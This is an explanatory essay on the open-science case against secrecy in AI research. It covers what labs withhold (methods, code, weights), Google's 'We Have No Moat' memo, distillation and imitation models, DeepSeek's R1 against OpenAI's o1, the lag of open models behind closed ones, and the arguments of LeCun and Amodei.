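# The open-science case against secrecy in AI research

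## What AI laboratories keep secret, and who objects

Open science is the practice of publishing methods, code and results so that others can check them and build on them. AI research largely worked this way until about 2020. Since then the frontier laboratories, the companies that train the most capable AI models, have published less and less about how they make those models. Some people in the field want the laboratories to guard their methods much better, so that competitors and rival states cannot copy them. Others, including some of the best-known scientists in AI, think this effort is futile, harmful or both.

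The dispute is hard to follow because "secrecy" and "openness" cover several different things, and people on both sides slide from one to another.

### Four things a laboratory can close

Suppose researchers at a company find a new training method that produces an equally good model with half the computation. The method begins as an idea that one engineer could explain to another over lunch. The company then writes the code that makes it work across thousands of chips. Running that code trains a model, producing a very large file of learned numbers called the model weights. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model. Finally, the company runs the model on its own machines as a paid service. Customers send in questions and get back answers without receiving the file.

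The company can publish or withhold each of these more or less separately. An unpublished idea or method that makes an AI model cheaper to train or more capable is called an algorithmic secret. The term does not cover the trained model itself. If the company posts the model file for anyone to download, it has released an open-weight model, whether or not it also publishes its training data and methods.

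An outsider gains something different from the method, the weights, the code and the paid service. A rival who learns the method must pay for its own training run before it benefits, but can then use the method in every later model. Someone who downloads the weights can run the model the same day and adapt it by fine-tuning (further training of an existing model, which is far cheaper than training a new one), but may not know how to build its successor. The code would save a rival months of engineering. It leaves out tacit knowledge, which people acquire by doing the work and cannot fully convey in writing, such as how to tell early on that an expensive training run is going wrong. A customer of the paid service gets neither the method nor the weights, but can collect many of the model's answers and train another model on them, a technique called distillation that gives the second model some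 of the first one's abilities.

Developers release different combinations of weights, training code and data. Paris, Guo and Moon, in *One of Silicon Valley’s Most Divisive Topics*, a study of press coverage of the subject, point out that Meta and Mistral AI published the weights of Llama 2 and Mistral 7B but not the training code or data, while the developers of OLMo published all three. OpenAI's 2020 research paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size (175 billion parameters, or weights) and the make-up of its training data, but the company kept the weights on its own servers and charged outsiders to use the model.

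| | Method | Training code | Weights | Use of the running model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | Largely published | Withheld | Withheld | Sold |
| GPT-4 (2023) | Withheld, apart from an outline | Withheld | Withheld | Sold |
| Llama 2 (2023) | Partly published | Withheld | Public | Anyone with the hardware |
| OLMo (2024) | Published | Published | Public | Anyone with the hardware |

A company with a reputation for openness may still disclose little about its methods. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, gave 13 developers scores out of 100 for what they disclose about their data, computing, models and users. Two developers of open-weight models, IBM and AI21 Labs, averaged 81. Three much more influential ones, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, averaged 30, which is below the average for all 13. Critics use the term "openwashing" for advertising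 such models as open. Nathan Lambert, who builds open language models himself, recommends in *Open-Source AI & Open Models Reading List* (2026) treating openness as a matter of degree that depends on licences, data access and the cost of running the model.

Arguments about secrecy also need to distinguish methods from weights. If an engineer changes employer and remembers a training method that halves the cost, that is evidence about how well companies can protect ideas, but it is only weak evidence about whether they can protect a file of hundreds of gigabytes, which nobody can memorise. Likewise, if a company gives away weights and wins a million users, that does not show that publishing its methods would benefit the company.

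### From routine publication to withheld methods

In the 2010s companies published much as universities did. Paris and colleagues recall that the makers of ResNet, a network for recognising images, and BERT, Google's language model, released them as open source alongside the research articles. Google gave away TensorFlow, its software for building neural networks, in 2015. Two years later its researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's large language models, and competitors could read about it immediately.

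OpenAI disclosed much less about GPT-4 than about GPT-3. The GPT-3 paper (2020) gave model sizes and data sources. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says that GPT-4 is a transformer-style model, that it learned to predict the next word fragment from public and licensed data, and that OpenAI then fine-tuned it with human feedback. It omits almost everything else about how GPT-4 was made, including its size and architecture, the hardware, the amount of computing, the construction of the dataset, and the training method. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". It also said it would share further details with outside parties who could advise it on weighing those two concerns against the scientific value of transparency. Customers could pay to use GPT-4 from the day the report came out.

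In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind, which had a long tradition of open research, had also tightened its rules on publication. According to Investing.com's summary, *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), the rules put a six-month embargo on certain papers and required researchers to get several approvals before publishing. Three former DeepMind scientists told the newspaper that the company was reluctant to release studies that might help competitors or make Google's Gemini model look bad next to its rivals. The second motive has nothing to do with protecting a discovery. DeepMind answered that it remained committed to advancing research while balancing strategic and competitive interests. The newspaper relied on seven current and former DeepMind scientists, as The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI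 innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) notes, so the account rests on insiders and not on a published policy. A six-month embargo is also milder than permanent secrecy, because the research can still be published afterward.

By 2026 the leading laboratories were publishing much about what their models can do but little about how they make them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the companies that no longer disclose the size, amount of training data or length of training for several of their most resource-intensive models. Of the 95 notable models of 2025 in the survey, 80 were released without their training code and only 4 had fully open-source training code; in 2020 the two groups were about equal in size. The list of notable models is hand-picked, but the selection is unlikely to explain so large a change.

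The transparency index also suggests that companies are disclosing less, though with a larger caveat. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and Meta's score halved. Part of the fall reflects changes to the index, because Wan and colleagues had replaced or revised many of the questions and added new companies. But they also found cases in which a company stopped disclosing something it had disclosed the year before. Training data and computing were among the subjects companies disclosed least about. Test results were much easier to find, but often lacked the detail outsiders would need to repeat the tests.

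Formal papers have become a small part of what AI companies publish. *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* ("More than half of AI startups have never published a research paper") (许, 2026) describes a study by the Stanford metascientist John Ioannidis of 317 AI "unicorns", private companies worth more than a billion dollars. Over half had never led a paper or preprint. OpenAI accounted for nearly 40 per cent of the sample's citations, yet only eight of its roughly 4,500 employees had led five or more papers. Ioannidis did not count blog posts or technical reports, and Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, replied that AI companies now publish much of their research in those forms. Ghosh thinks that where a company publishes matters less than whether it releases enough code, data or weights for others to verify the result. That seems the right test, but a count of papers and citations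 cannot show how many companies would pass it.

Two reports from the autumn of 2026 show secrecy extending to outside safety reviews and to access to the models themselves. Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had pressed for a large say over what outside safety reviewers may publish, because they feared that reviewers working inside the company would carry trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic replied that reviewers it has worked with before decide for themselves what to publish, though it keeps a right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said that it removes secret details but does not seek to approve whole reports. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, describes staff who doubt that their companies can ever safely release their strongest internal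 models. The company in the example would then have the method, the code and the model, but would never open the paid service.

### Why laboratories and governments want secrecy

The simplest reason for secrecy is commercial. A company that has spent heavily to find a way to halve its training costs wants its competitors to keep paying full price. Businesses call a lasting advantage that competitors cannot easily copy a moat. In the drug industry, patents provide one by letting a firm publish a finding and still own it. Patents have worked badly in AI. Researchers quoted by 许 cite the transformer as a cautionary example, because Google patented parts of it but nobody pays Google for using it.

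*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports similar reasoning from 2025 interviews with 25 researchers about models able to speed up AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep such models for internal use, and only a fifth expected a public release. Protecting a competitive lead came up in 12 interviews. Six researchers mentioned the danger that abilities would spread, for instance by distillation. But ten also mentioned financial pressure to release the models, since a laboratory that must keep raising billions has to show revenue and earns little from a model it hides.

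Governments worry about rival states, and Washington worries mainly about China. A published method that halves the cost of training halves it for Chinese laboratories too, which weakens any policy that tries to hold China back by limiting its supply of chips. Lambert and others see the same competition as a reason for openness, and in the ATOM Project, a 2025 appeal, he argued that the United States should respond to it by investing in open models.

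The remaining reason for secrecy is the risk of misuse, which is greater for weights than for ideas. Once a company has published a model's weights, it cannot take them back, watch what people do with them, or stop anyone from removing the safeguards. Paris and colleagues list fraud, cyberattacks and biological weapons among the feared results, but note that research had not yet supported some of these fears. Publishing a training method is less directly dangerous, because someone must still pay to train a harmful model with it. Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at Berkeley whom 许 quotes, thinks that both published and secret research may speed the development of models with serious social and safety problems. If so, the choice between openness and secrecy matters less than either side supposes.

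### Who objects, and what they stand to gain

The objectors do not all object to the same closure, and most have something at stake.

The most prominent objector is Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks. He defended openness for years as Meta's chief AI scientist, then left to found a startup, AMI. There he works on "world models", systems meant to learn how the physical world behaves. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports that he considers large language models a dead end. As a newcomer with an unproven approach, AMI has much to gain from a field in which everyone shares. But it also keeps some things to itself. Begeek's *World models* (2026) lists it among the startups that stay vague about their future products, although this concerns business plans rather than research.

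Meta became known in AI for its open-weight models, but it has not always kept to that policy. Its interest is commercial. Companies that give models away can gain a good reputation, set standards that others follow, get free improvements from outside programmers, and hire people who already know their tools. They can get these benefits without publishing their training methods, and Meta's low transparency score suggests that it has largely not published its own.

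In a leaked 2023 memo, a Google employee argued that the company had no moat against open models. He was trying to change his employer's strategy and wrote for colleagues, not the public, so his account is less self-serving than most.

Academic scientists want methods, code and data because their careers depend on publishing and they can't check the companies' results or build on them otherwise. Some people in business share the complaint. Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, whose startup Iris.ai makes AI tools for scientists, told The Next Web that DeepMind's new rules marked "the end of an era of openness". The Information reported in June 2026 that Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, had urged academics to publish more openly because the frontier companies publish less.

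Asian American scholars' groups are concerned about how enforcement affects people. They want to protect their members from a repeat of the China Initiative, a US Justice Department programme that ran from 2018 to 2022 and targeted economic espionage linked to China, but also prosecuted academics over undisclosed ties. They would not object to a company keeping all its methods secret, so long as it did not treat ancestry as a warning sign.

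Some people also want research opened for the sake of safety. Cotra (2026), in *Total research transparency would be nice*, discusses a plan by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, for the United States and China to jointly regulate frontier AI and make all AI research public, including training code and architecture designs. The purpose is to spot dangerous work and agree to ban it, which is nearly the opposite of what LeCun wants from openness.

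The case against secrecy rests on three claims. The first is that secrecy gains a laboratory little time, because its ideas reach competitors anyway. The second is that secrecy slows the laboratory down, because it gives up the corrections, contributions and recruits that open research attracts. The third is that enforcing secrecy harms people and science, because suspicion falls on researchers of Chinese origin and drives talent away. Each claim needs its own evidence. A laboratory might profit from a method that halves its costs even if competitors learn it within a year. Security measures that protect the method might still be unjust to the people who invented it.

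## The claim that ideas spread anyway, and Google's "We Have No Moat" memo

On 4 May 2023 the newsletter SemiAnalysis published an internal Google document whose writer thought that neither Google nor OpenAI could stay ahead by keeping its technology secret. Patel and Ahmad (2023), in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, wrote that an anonymous person had shared the text on a public Discord server and that they had confirmed it came from a Google researcher. They stressed that it was one employee's opinion, and said that they and the other researchers they asked disagreed with it.

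Two months later Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told The Verge that he believed the memo was real but disagreed with its conclusions. According to an account on techyes, he had not read it in detail. His disagreement is weak evidence either way, since the head of a lab could hardly say publicly that the lab had no advantage.

### What the memo argued

In February 2023 Meta announced a language model called LLaMA but did not release its weights publicly. Someone leaked them within about a week, and volunteers began to improve the model.

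Volunteers could afford to fine-tune models because of a technique called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. A model's weights are stored in large tables of numbers (matrices), and ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every number in them. LoRA leaves the original matrix W unchanged and adds a learned correction, the product of two thin matrices B and A, so that the new matrix is W + BA. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it has about 16.8 million numbers. If B is 4,096 by 8 and A is 8 by 4,096, the correction takes only 65,536 numbers, which is 256 times fewer. Thinner matrices save more, and the memo's writer put the reduction at up to several thousand times. With LoRA, fine-tuning a model of a popular size cost about $100. Volunteers could also share these small corrections and combine them, so that one person's work on dialogue could build on another's work on following instructions.

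The memo cited evidence that open models were catching up with ChatGPT. *Leaked Google document* (Willison, 2023) describes a chart in the memo in which GPT-4 graded the answers of several models, with ChatGPT set at 100 per cent. The raw LLaMA model scored 68, a fine-tuned version called Alpaca 76 and another called Vicuna 92, and all three came out within three weeks of each other. The memo called this grading method suspect, but it also cited comparisons by human users. People shown answers from ChatGPT and from Koala, a Berkeley model that cost $100 to train, preferred Koala or had no preference more than half the time. Open Assistant, a volunteer project, scored 48.3 per cent to ChatGPT's 51.7.

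He concluded from this that outside progress would dilute the value of whatever Google held back, since research institutions all over the world were now building on one another's work. Google's researchers also kept leaving for other companies, so he concluded that Google should assume its rivals knew everything it knew. "Until we stem that tide," he wrote, "secrecy is a moot point."

That sentence contains a condition that people who quote the memo tend to drop. If Google could keep its researchers, or stop those who left from using what they knew (vetting staff is one proposed means), then by the writer's own reasoning secrecy would have some value again. He was also describing moves to companies such as OpenAI. Those moves may explain why a few rich laboratories know much the same things, but the researchers who left didn't take Google's methods to volunteers working on laptops.

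The volunteers' progress doesn't show that secret methods get out, either. The leak from Meta gave people the weights of a model that Meta had already paid to train, and Microsoft researchers had published LoRA in 2021. The memo's best evidence therefore shows how fast outsiders can move once they have a good model and published techniques. The memo contains hardly any evidence about whether a company can keep an unpublished method to itself.

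In July 2024, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued in an open letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, that closed models would leak through theft. He wrote that America's adversaries are good at espionage, that a model fits on a thumb drive, and that most technology companies are far from able to stop the theft. Closing models, he argued, would therefore keep them from universities and small businesses but not from rival states. This argument is about weights, and a spy who steals them still has to work out how to train the next model. It also depends on poor security, which companies can improve, much as the memo's argument depends on staff continuing to leave. A year later, Nolan's *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’* (2025) reported that he had become more cautious, although Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reported that Meta was planning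 to release some open models again.

### Did the cheap copies really catch up?

Within weeks of the memo, a group at Berkeley tested its central piece of evidence. The group was well placed to do so because the eight people who wrote the study included all seven who had built Koala. AIhub's *Koala* (2023) explains that Koala was trained partly on conversations with ChatGPT that users had posted online, which made it a product of distillation.

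In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained a series of such copies on top of open models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, using up to 150 million tokens (word fragments) of imitation data. About 70 crowd workers compared the copies' answers to 255 prompts with ChatGPT's, without knowing which model had written which, and rated roughly 70 per cent of the copies' answers as equal or better. This result is consistent with the memo, but on standard tests of knowledge, programming and problem solving, the copies did no better than the original models and sometimes did worse.

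The 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model scored 20 on a test of factual questions before it was trained on any ChatGPT output, while ChatGPT scored 31. After training on a broad collection of ChatGPT conversations, LLaMA's score fell to 15. It had learned ChatGPT's style, including its lists, summaries and confident tone, and crowd workers who did not check the facts mistook this for ability. When the researchers instead trained LLaMA on 6,000 ChatGPT answers to questions like those on the test, it scored 27. Imitation was therefore a fairly easy way to copy a narrow skill but not general ability.

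Starting from a larger base model helped much more than adding imitation data. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that companies with a lead in data, computing or algorithms could keep it, while a company that had only fine-tuned somebody else's model was easy to copy. They tested only simple imitation methods on fairly weak base models, and said better methods might change the result.

### The forecast against the 2026 record

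The memo's writer predicted that open models would eventually eclipse OpenAI's unless the company changed its stance on open source. OpenAI has since released some open-weight models but has kept its best ones closed. As of December 2026, those closed models remain ahead of open ones, though only narrowly on some tests.

In late October, the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 first among the leading models, with 58 points, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra second, with 57. The two companies held the top five places. The best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 46, and Moonshot posted its weights a week later. But only days before this ranking, Kimi had beaten GPT-6 Astra on the previous version of the same index, Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*. *키미 K3.1 프로* ("Kimi K3.1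 Pro") (송, 2026) put Kimi's score at 55 and GPT-6 Astra's at 53.

The new version draws 60 per cent of its score from tests whose questions or answers are private. Developers can train on public tests, or on close imitations of them, so the newer ranking is probably the better guide. Some of the difference may reflect the choice of new tests, which included hard scientific work that Kimi did badly on.

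By the newest estimate, the best open-weight model is about three months behind closed models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long ago a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, up from 64 days when its weights were released. The lag grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

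Other measurements give longer lags. Epoch AI, a research institute, found an average lag of four months for January to May 2026, up from three months between 2023 and October 2025. It counts an open model as having caught up once the closed one is no longer significantly better. If the open model's estimated score had to be higher, the average would be six months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks the models can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

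All of these estimates probably understate the laboratories' lead, because they count from when a company releases a model rather than from when it first has one. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, published in the same newsletter as the memo, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) point out that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release.

The memo's writer was roughly right that the gap would stay small, but wrong about who would keep it small. Well-funded companies, not hobbyists with $100, trained the open models that nearly caught up. He also told Google that giant models were slowing it down and that it should take models of under 20 billion parameters more seriously, but Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 3 trillion.

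He also doubted that customers would pay for a restricted model when a free one was about as good. Many do choose the free one. Hall reports in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that seven of the ten most-used models on the OpenRouter marketplace in August 2026 were Chinese and open-weight. But Cloutier and colleagues estimate that Anthropic has added more than $65 billion in annual revenue since May 2025. They also still prefer Anthropic's closed Fable 5 for their own work, even though an open model beat it on their tests.

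### OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1

The lag between open and closed models is only an indirect sign of how fast secrets spread, because it also depends on money, chips and willingness to release models. A better test is a case where a lab hid a specific method and a competitor soon had something similar.

OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024. The model writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, which makes it much better at mathematics and programming. OpenAI said it used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. It also said that results improved with more training and with more time to reason. It withheld the details of the training method and showed customers a summary instead of the raw reasoning, citing competitive advantage as one reason for hiding the reasoning.

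On 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, along with its weights and a paper on how it had trained them. This was 130 days after o1-preview, the same lag Raschka gives. Cloutier and colleagues used harder tests and found R1 still 12 points short. By their measure, DeepSeek closed the gap with an updated version in May, eight and a half months after o1-preview.

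How did DeepSeek do it? The possible explanations have very different consequences for secrecy.

Much of what DeepSeek needed was public. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI had published a paper on rewarding a model's individual steps of reasoning, and that by mid-2024 every major laboratory was publishing research on letting models compute for longer before answering. DeepSeek had also developed its own reinforcement-learning algorithm, which it published in February 2024, seven months before o1, and later used for R1. The R1 paper describes an experiment called R1-Zero, in which a model learned to reason from rewards for correct answers and proper formatting, without worked examples to imitate. Moonshot published a similar method the same week, so the idea was probably within reach of other laboratories by then.

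Still, this wasn't quite independent discovery, because OpenAI's release of o1 had shown everybody that the approach worked. That is valuable information for a company deciding how to use a limited supply of chips. OpenAI could not have hidden it with any security measure while still selling the model.

Distillation may have helped too. OpenAI told the Financial Times in January 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on its models' outputs. DeepSeek later denied copying OpenAI's reasoning but acknowledged that the web pages used to train its base model included text written by OpenAI's models. Outsiders can't tell how much distillation contributed. Hiding o1's reasoning must have limited it, since customers could collect the model's answers but not the steps that led to them.

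DeepSeek's paper shows how useful those steps are. The company trained smaller open models on about 800,000 examples, most of them containing R1's full written reasoning, and one of these models outperformed another of the same size trained directly with reinforcement learning. Distillation worked far better than Gudibande and colleagues had found in 2023, at least for reasoning and with stronger base models. A laboratory that wants to protect its lead therefore has good reason to hide its models' written reasoning, even if it can't keep the underlying idea secret.

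The remaining possible routes are theft and staff moves. Nobody has publicly shown that a spy took o1's code or that an employee carried its method to DeepSeek. This is weak evidence that neither happened, because a successful thief leaves few traces and a victim may prefer to keep quiet.

DeepSeek most likely combined published research with good work of its own and the hint that o1 provided, with distillation playing some smaller part. If so, guarding the building and screening the staff would not have prevented R1, which supports an important part of the open-science case. But this is only one case, and it favours the open-science side because the research behind o1 dates largely from years when laboratories still published a lot. A method built on several years of unpublished work would leave competitors with fewer clues.

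Yann LeCun, then still at Meta, wrote in January 2025 that DeepSeek's performance showed open models overtaking proprietary ones, not China overtaking the United States. He said DeepSeek had benefited from open research and open software, such as Meta's PyTorch and Llama, had added its own ideas, and had published the result for everybody to use. This is a fair description of how DeepSeek worked, but "overtaking" was too strong, since R1 was months behind when it appeared. Meta had also chosen to give PyTorch and Llama away, so DeepSeek's use of them shows that published work spreads, which nobody disputes.

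### How much is a delay worth?

Defenders of secrecy can accept nearly all of this. They don't need a secret to last for ever, only long enough to be useful.

Suppose, for illustration, that new ideas halve the computing needed for a given result every 8 months. A laboratory whose ideas take d months to reach its competitors can then match a competitor with 2^(d/8) times its computing power. With a delay of 6 months, that factor is 2^0.75, or about 1.7, so a laboratory that spends $10 billion on training could match a competitor that spends $17 billion. With a delay of 2 months, the factor is 2^0.25, or about 1.2, and the same laboratory could match a competitor that spends $12 billion. Better security that lengthened the delay from 2 months to 6 would therefore be equivalent to about 40 per cent more computing power.

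The 8 months is an assumption. If ideas instead halved the computing needed every 4 months, a 6-month delay would be worth a factor of 2.8. The faster research moves, the more a short delay is worth, and the weaker the objection that "it will leak within the year" becomes. But the calculation also assumes that competitors get all of a laboratory's ideas late and find none of them independently. With o1, they found a good part of the method themselves. Keeping one secret for 6 months, while the others leak or are found by someone else, is worth much less than a factor of 1.7.

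Tacit knowledge lengthens the delay. Each person who leaves Google knows only part of how a large model is built, though the memo's writer assumed they took everything with them, and a new employer may lack the code and colleagues that made the method work. Even a published method takes skill to use. Meta had far more chips than DeepSeek, and R1's method had been public since January 2025, yet the Llama 4 models Meta released that April disappointed. This is only suggestive, because their development began well before R1's release. Tacit knowledge also weakens the case for secrecy a little, because a laboratory that publishes a method gives away less than it seems to.

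Computing power doesn't leak either. If two companies know the same methods but one has ten times the chips, the one with more chips can train larger models and try more experiments. It might stay ahead without secrets, which makes secrecy look less necessary. But chips have not protected the leaders as well as one might expect. Epoch AI's data put Kimi K2.5, an open model released in January 2026, within two points of OpenAI's GPT-5, released less than six months earlier. Epoch estimates that Kimi needed only about an eleventh of the training computation, though its figure for GPT-5 is speculative. At the rate of progress in the illustration, six months of new ideas would reduce the computation needed by a factor of 1.7, so most of the apparent saving must have another explanation, such as faster progress, distillation, training aimed at the tests, or errors in the estimate.

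To the extent that better methods were responsible, they support Washington's worry that such methods weaken its limits on chip sales to China. Ynetnews' *AI pioneer warns China could outpace the West* describes how the resulting chip shortage has also pushed Chinese companies to find efficient methods of their own. American laboratories can't keep those methods secret.

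## LeCun and Meta on why openness beats secrecy

Yann LeCun has argued for years, first at Meta and now at AMI, that a laboratory might do better to publish its methods even if it could keep them secret. He has given different reasons to different audiences, some for publishing methods and others for releasing weights.

### Publication as a check on researchers

In December 2025, soon after announcing that he would leave Meta, LeCun said on the podcast The Information Bottleneck (*EP20*, 2025) that work hardly counts as research unless researchers publish it, because people fool themselves. A team inside a company gets excited about its own project, then its managers do too, and nobody notices that a group elsewhere has something better. Researchers also take more care over their methods when they expect outsiders to examine their work.

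LeCun also thinks publishing keeps scientists motivated. Research can take years to affect a product, if it ever does. If a company makes scientists keep their work secret in the meantime, they have no results to show for those years or to build a reputation on.

The Berkeley study of imitation models is a good example of this kind of correction. The Google memo cited Koala's apparent success, but the people who had built Koala ran harder tests and published results that undercut that success.

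The best objection is that OpenAI and Anthropic publish little about how they make their models, yet their models are the strongest available. A company that trains and sells models also has another check on its ideas, because if a new training method doesn't work, the next model disappoints, and customers and outside testers soon find out. LeCun's warning applies better to research years away from any product, which is the kind AMI does. The closed laboratories also don't seem short of recruits, since OpenAI alone employs thousands of people, and high pay and plentiful chips presumably make up for much of the secrecy.

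LeCun might answer that these companies are deceiving themselves about something bigger. In the same interview he called the plan to reach superintelligence by scaling up language models "complete bullshit". But if he is right, secrecy did not cause the mistake. The companies adopted the approach when researchers were still publishing freely, and open developers such as Meta and DeepSeek adopted it too.

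### Linux, PyTorch and the price of a training run

LeCun's case for open AI models draws on an argument about shared platforms that is older than modern AI. In his written statement to the US Senate's intelligence committee in September 2023, *Testimony of Yann LeCun*, LeCun (2023) pointed out that the internet and all cloud computing services run on open-source software such as Linux. He expected the AI industry to build on an open model in the same way, instead of dozens of companies each building their own. He expected the technology to "progress faster, more reliably, and more securely" as a result, because many people would be testing and repairing it.

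PyTorch, Meta's free software for building neural networks, is already a successful example of openness in AI. Meta's competitors use it and contribute to it, and in 2022 Meta handed it to a foundation that several of them help run.

But a model is much harder to improve collectively than a program. A programmer who finds a fault in Linux can fix a few lines on a laptop and send the fix to the maintainers, who can pass it on to everyone. Thousands of these fixes add up because each one takes little work and can be added separately. Nobody can repair a language model by editing its weights by hand. People can fine-tune their own copies, but the developer usually starts its next major model with a new training run, which only a few organisations can afford. The comparison with Linux works well for PyTorch and fairly well for published training methods, but much less well for the models themselves.

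LeCun accepts that the cost is a problem. In a speech at the United Nations in June 2026, he said that large language models need enormous computing power and that most countries may be unable to build their own (transcript in Belshaw, 2026, *On the importance of Open Source AI*). He proposed that they build one together through Project Tapestry, which he and some colleagues had started after he left Meta. Participants would train a shared model on their own computers and exchange its parameters but not their data. In the simplest version of such a scheme, everyone starts with the same parameters, trains a copy on local data for a while, and sends the resulting parameters to a coordinator, which averages them and sends the average back for the next round.

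This would divide the bill without reducing it, and sending data between sites would add delays. A model the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 3 trillion parameters. At two bytes each, a full copy is 6 terabytes, which takes about 80 minutes to send over a 10-gigabit-per-second line. Engineers can compress the updates and exchange them less often, but a single data centre doesn't have this problem. In June LeCun reported a first workshop and a growing list of partners, but there was no model yet.

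### Would openness keep America ahead?

LeCun told the senators that the free exchange of papers, code and trained models had made the United States the leader in AI. He argued that by continuing to share, Americans could improve their models faster than adversaries could obtain and build on them.

This fits poorly with the claim that ideas reach everyone anyway. If Chinese laboratories pick up even unpublished ideas within months, they will pick up published ones sooner, and it is hard to see how publishing keeps anyone ahead of them. Mark Warner, chairman of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, had raised a similar worry in his opening remarks. According to the committee's official record, *Open Hearing* (2024), he said that releasing weights and code helps foreign governments just as it helps startups, university researchers and hobbyists.

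LeCun answered that ideas reach everyone, but at different speeds. He said that a new idea spreads very quickly into the local industry, and that Silicon Valley is concentrated in one place because information flows so fast there. Countries whose researchers are more isolated benefit less.

He credited this point to another witness, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University. Ding distinguishes a country's ability to invent from its ability to spread inventions through its economy, and he found China far weaker at spreading them. By his count, China had 29 universities that met a basic standard for training AI engineers, compared with 159 in the United States. Chinese businesses were also slow to adopt cloud computing and industrial software.

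Ding drew a more limited conclusion from this than LeCun did. Warner asked him whether open release would let China's military and intelligence services gain from American work. Ding replied that openness made sense for basic infrastructure, such as the protocols that let computers find one another on the internet, but he was less convinced that it suited specific, powerful models. For those he preferred OpenAI's approach with ChatGPT, which outsiders can use under rules the company sets. He noted that Chinese developers could not use it.

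The two men agreed more than this exchange suggests, because LeCun conceded in both his written and spoken testimony that not every model can or should be open. He wanted an open basic model for the industry to build on, with room for proprietary models as well. They still disagreed about whether a very capable general model is infrastructure, like an internet protocol, or a product with dangers of its own.

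Events since 2023 have weakened the argument about American leadership. Ding's figures describe a whole economy, so they are of little use in judging how fast a few excellent laboratories can put published research to use. DeepSeek and Moonshot did so very quickly, and the best open-weight models now come from China. LeCun had hoped that everyone would build on American models that "represent and share our values". His defenders can fairly reply that American companies stopped releasing their best work openly, so nobody has really tried his policy.

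The explanation from Silicon Valley also has a weakness, because a paper posted online reaches Beijing and Palo Alto on the same day. Tacit knowledge does travel faster within the Valley, but it spreads through people who change jobs or meet for dinner, whether or not their employers publish. If this is the source of the American advantage, it is a stronger reason to let engineers move between companies and talk to one another than it is to publish.

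### Who controls the answers

LeCun's argument at the United Nations was mainly political. People increasingly ask AI assistants questions instead of going to a library or an original source, and he expects assistants in smart glasses to accompany them all day. If a handful of American and Chinese companies own all the assistants, those companies will decide what everybody else reads. He said that no AI system is free of bias, so people need many different ones, just as they need many newspapers. His solution is an open model that anybody can fine-tune for their own language, culture and values. He compared restricting access to AI on security grounds to restricting the printing press in the fifteenth century.

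In November LeCun directed this argument at Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. He accused Amodei of exaggerating the dangers of AI ever since GPT-2 to get open models outlawed and keep control himself, Faisal reports in *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud* (2026). LeCun was responding to a video of Amodei testifying to Congress, which 观察者网 dates to July 2023 in *图灵奖得主锐评Anthropic掌门人* ("Turing Award winner's sharp verdict on Anthropic's chief") (2026).

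OpenAI at first held back its language model GPT-2 in 2019, when Amodei was research director, for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news. That fear looks overdone. 观察者网 cites a test by Cornell researchers in which the full model's text scored 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, compared with 6.72 for a version half its size that was already public. But a model that wrote passable fake news is a poor guide to the dangers of later models. Amodei now worries about cyberattacks and biological weapons.

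Amodei's case for control, which does not depend on GPT-2, is that nobody can monitor or recall a model once its weights are public. He told senators in 2023 that the model is then "entirely out of your hands", according to *Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO and Academic Leaders*, from Senator Blumenthal's office. He repeated the point in a July 2026 statement published by Anthropic and doubted that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he wrote, a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a defence would take years.

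In the same statement, Amodei denied ever calling for a ban on open-weight models and described those without dangerous capabilities as a public good. He asked instead for tighter controls on chip sales to China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. LeCun's accusation therefore overstates what Amodei has proposed.

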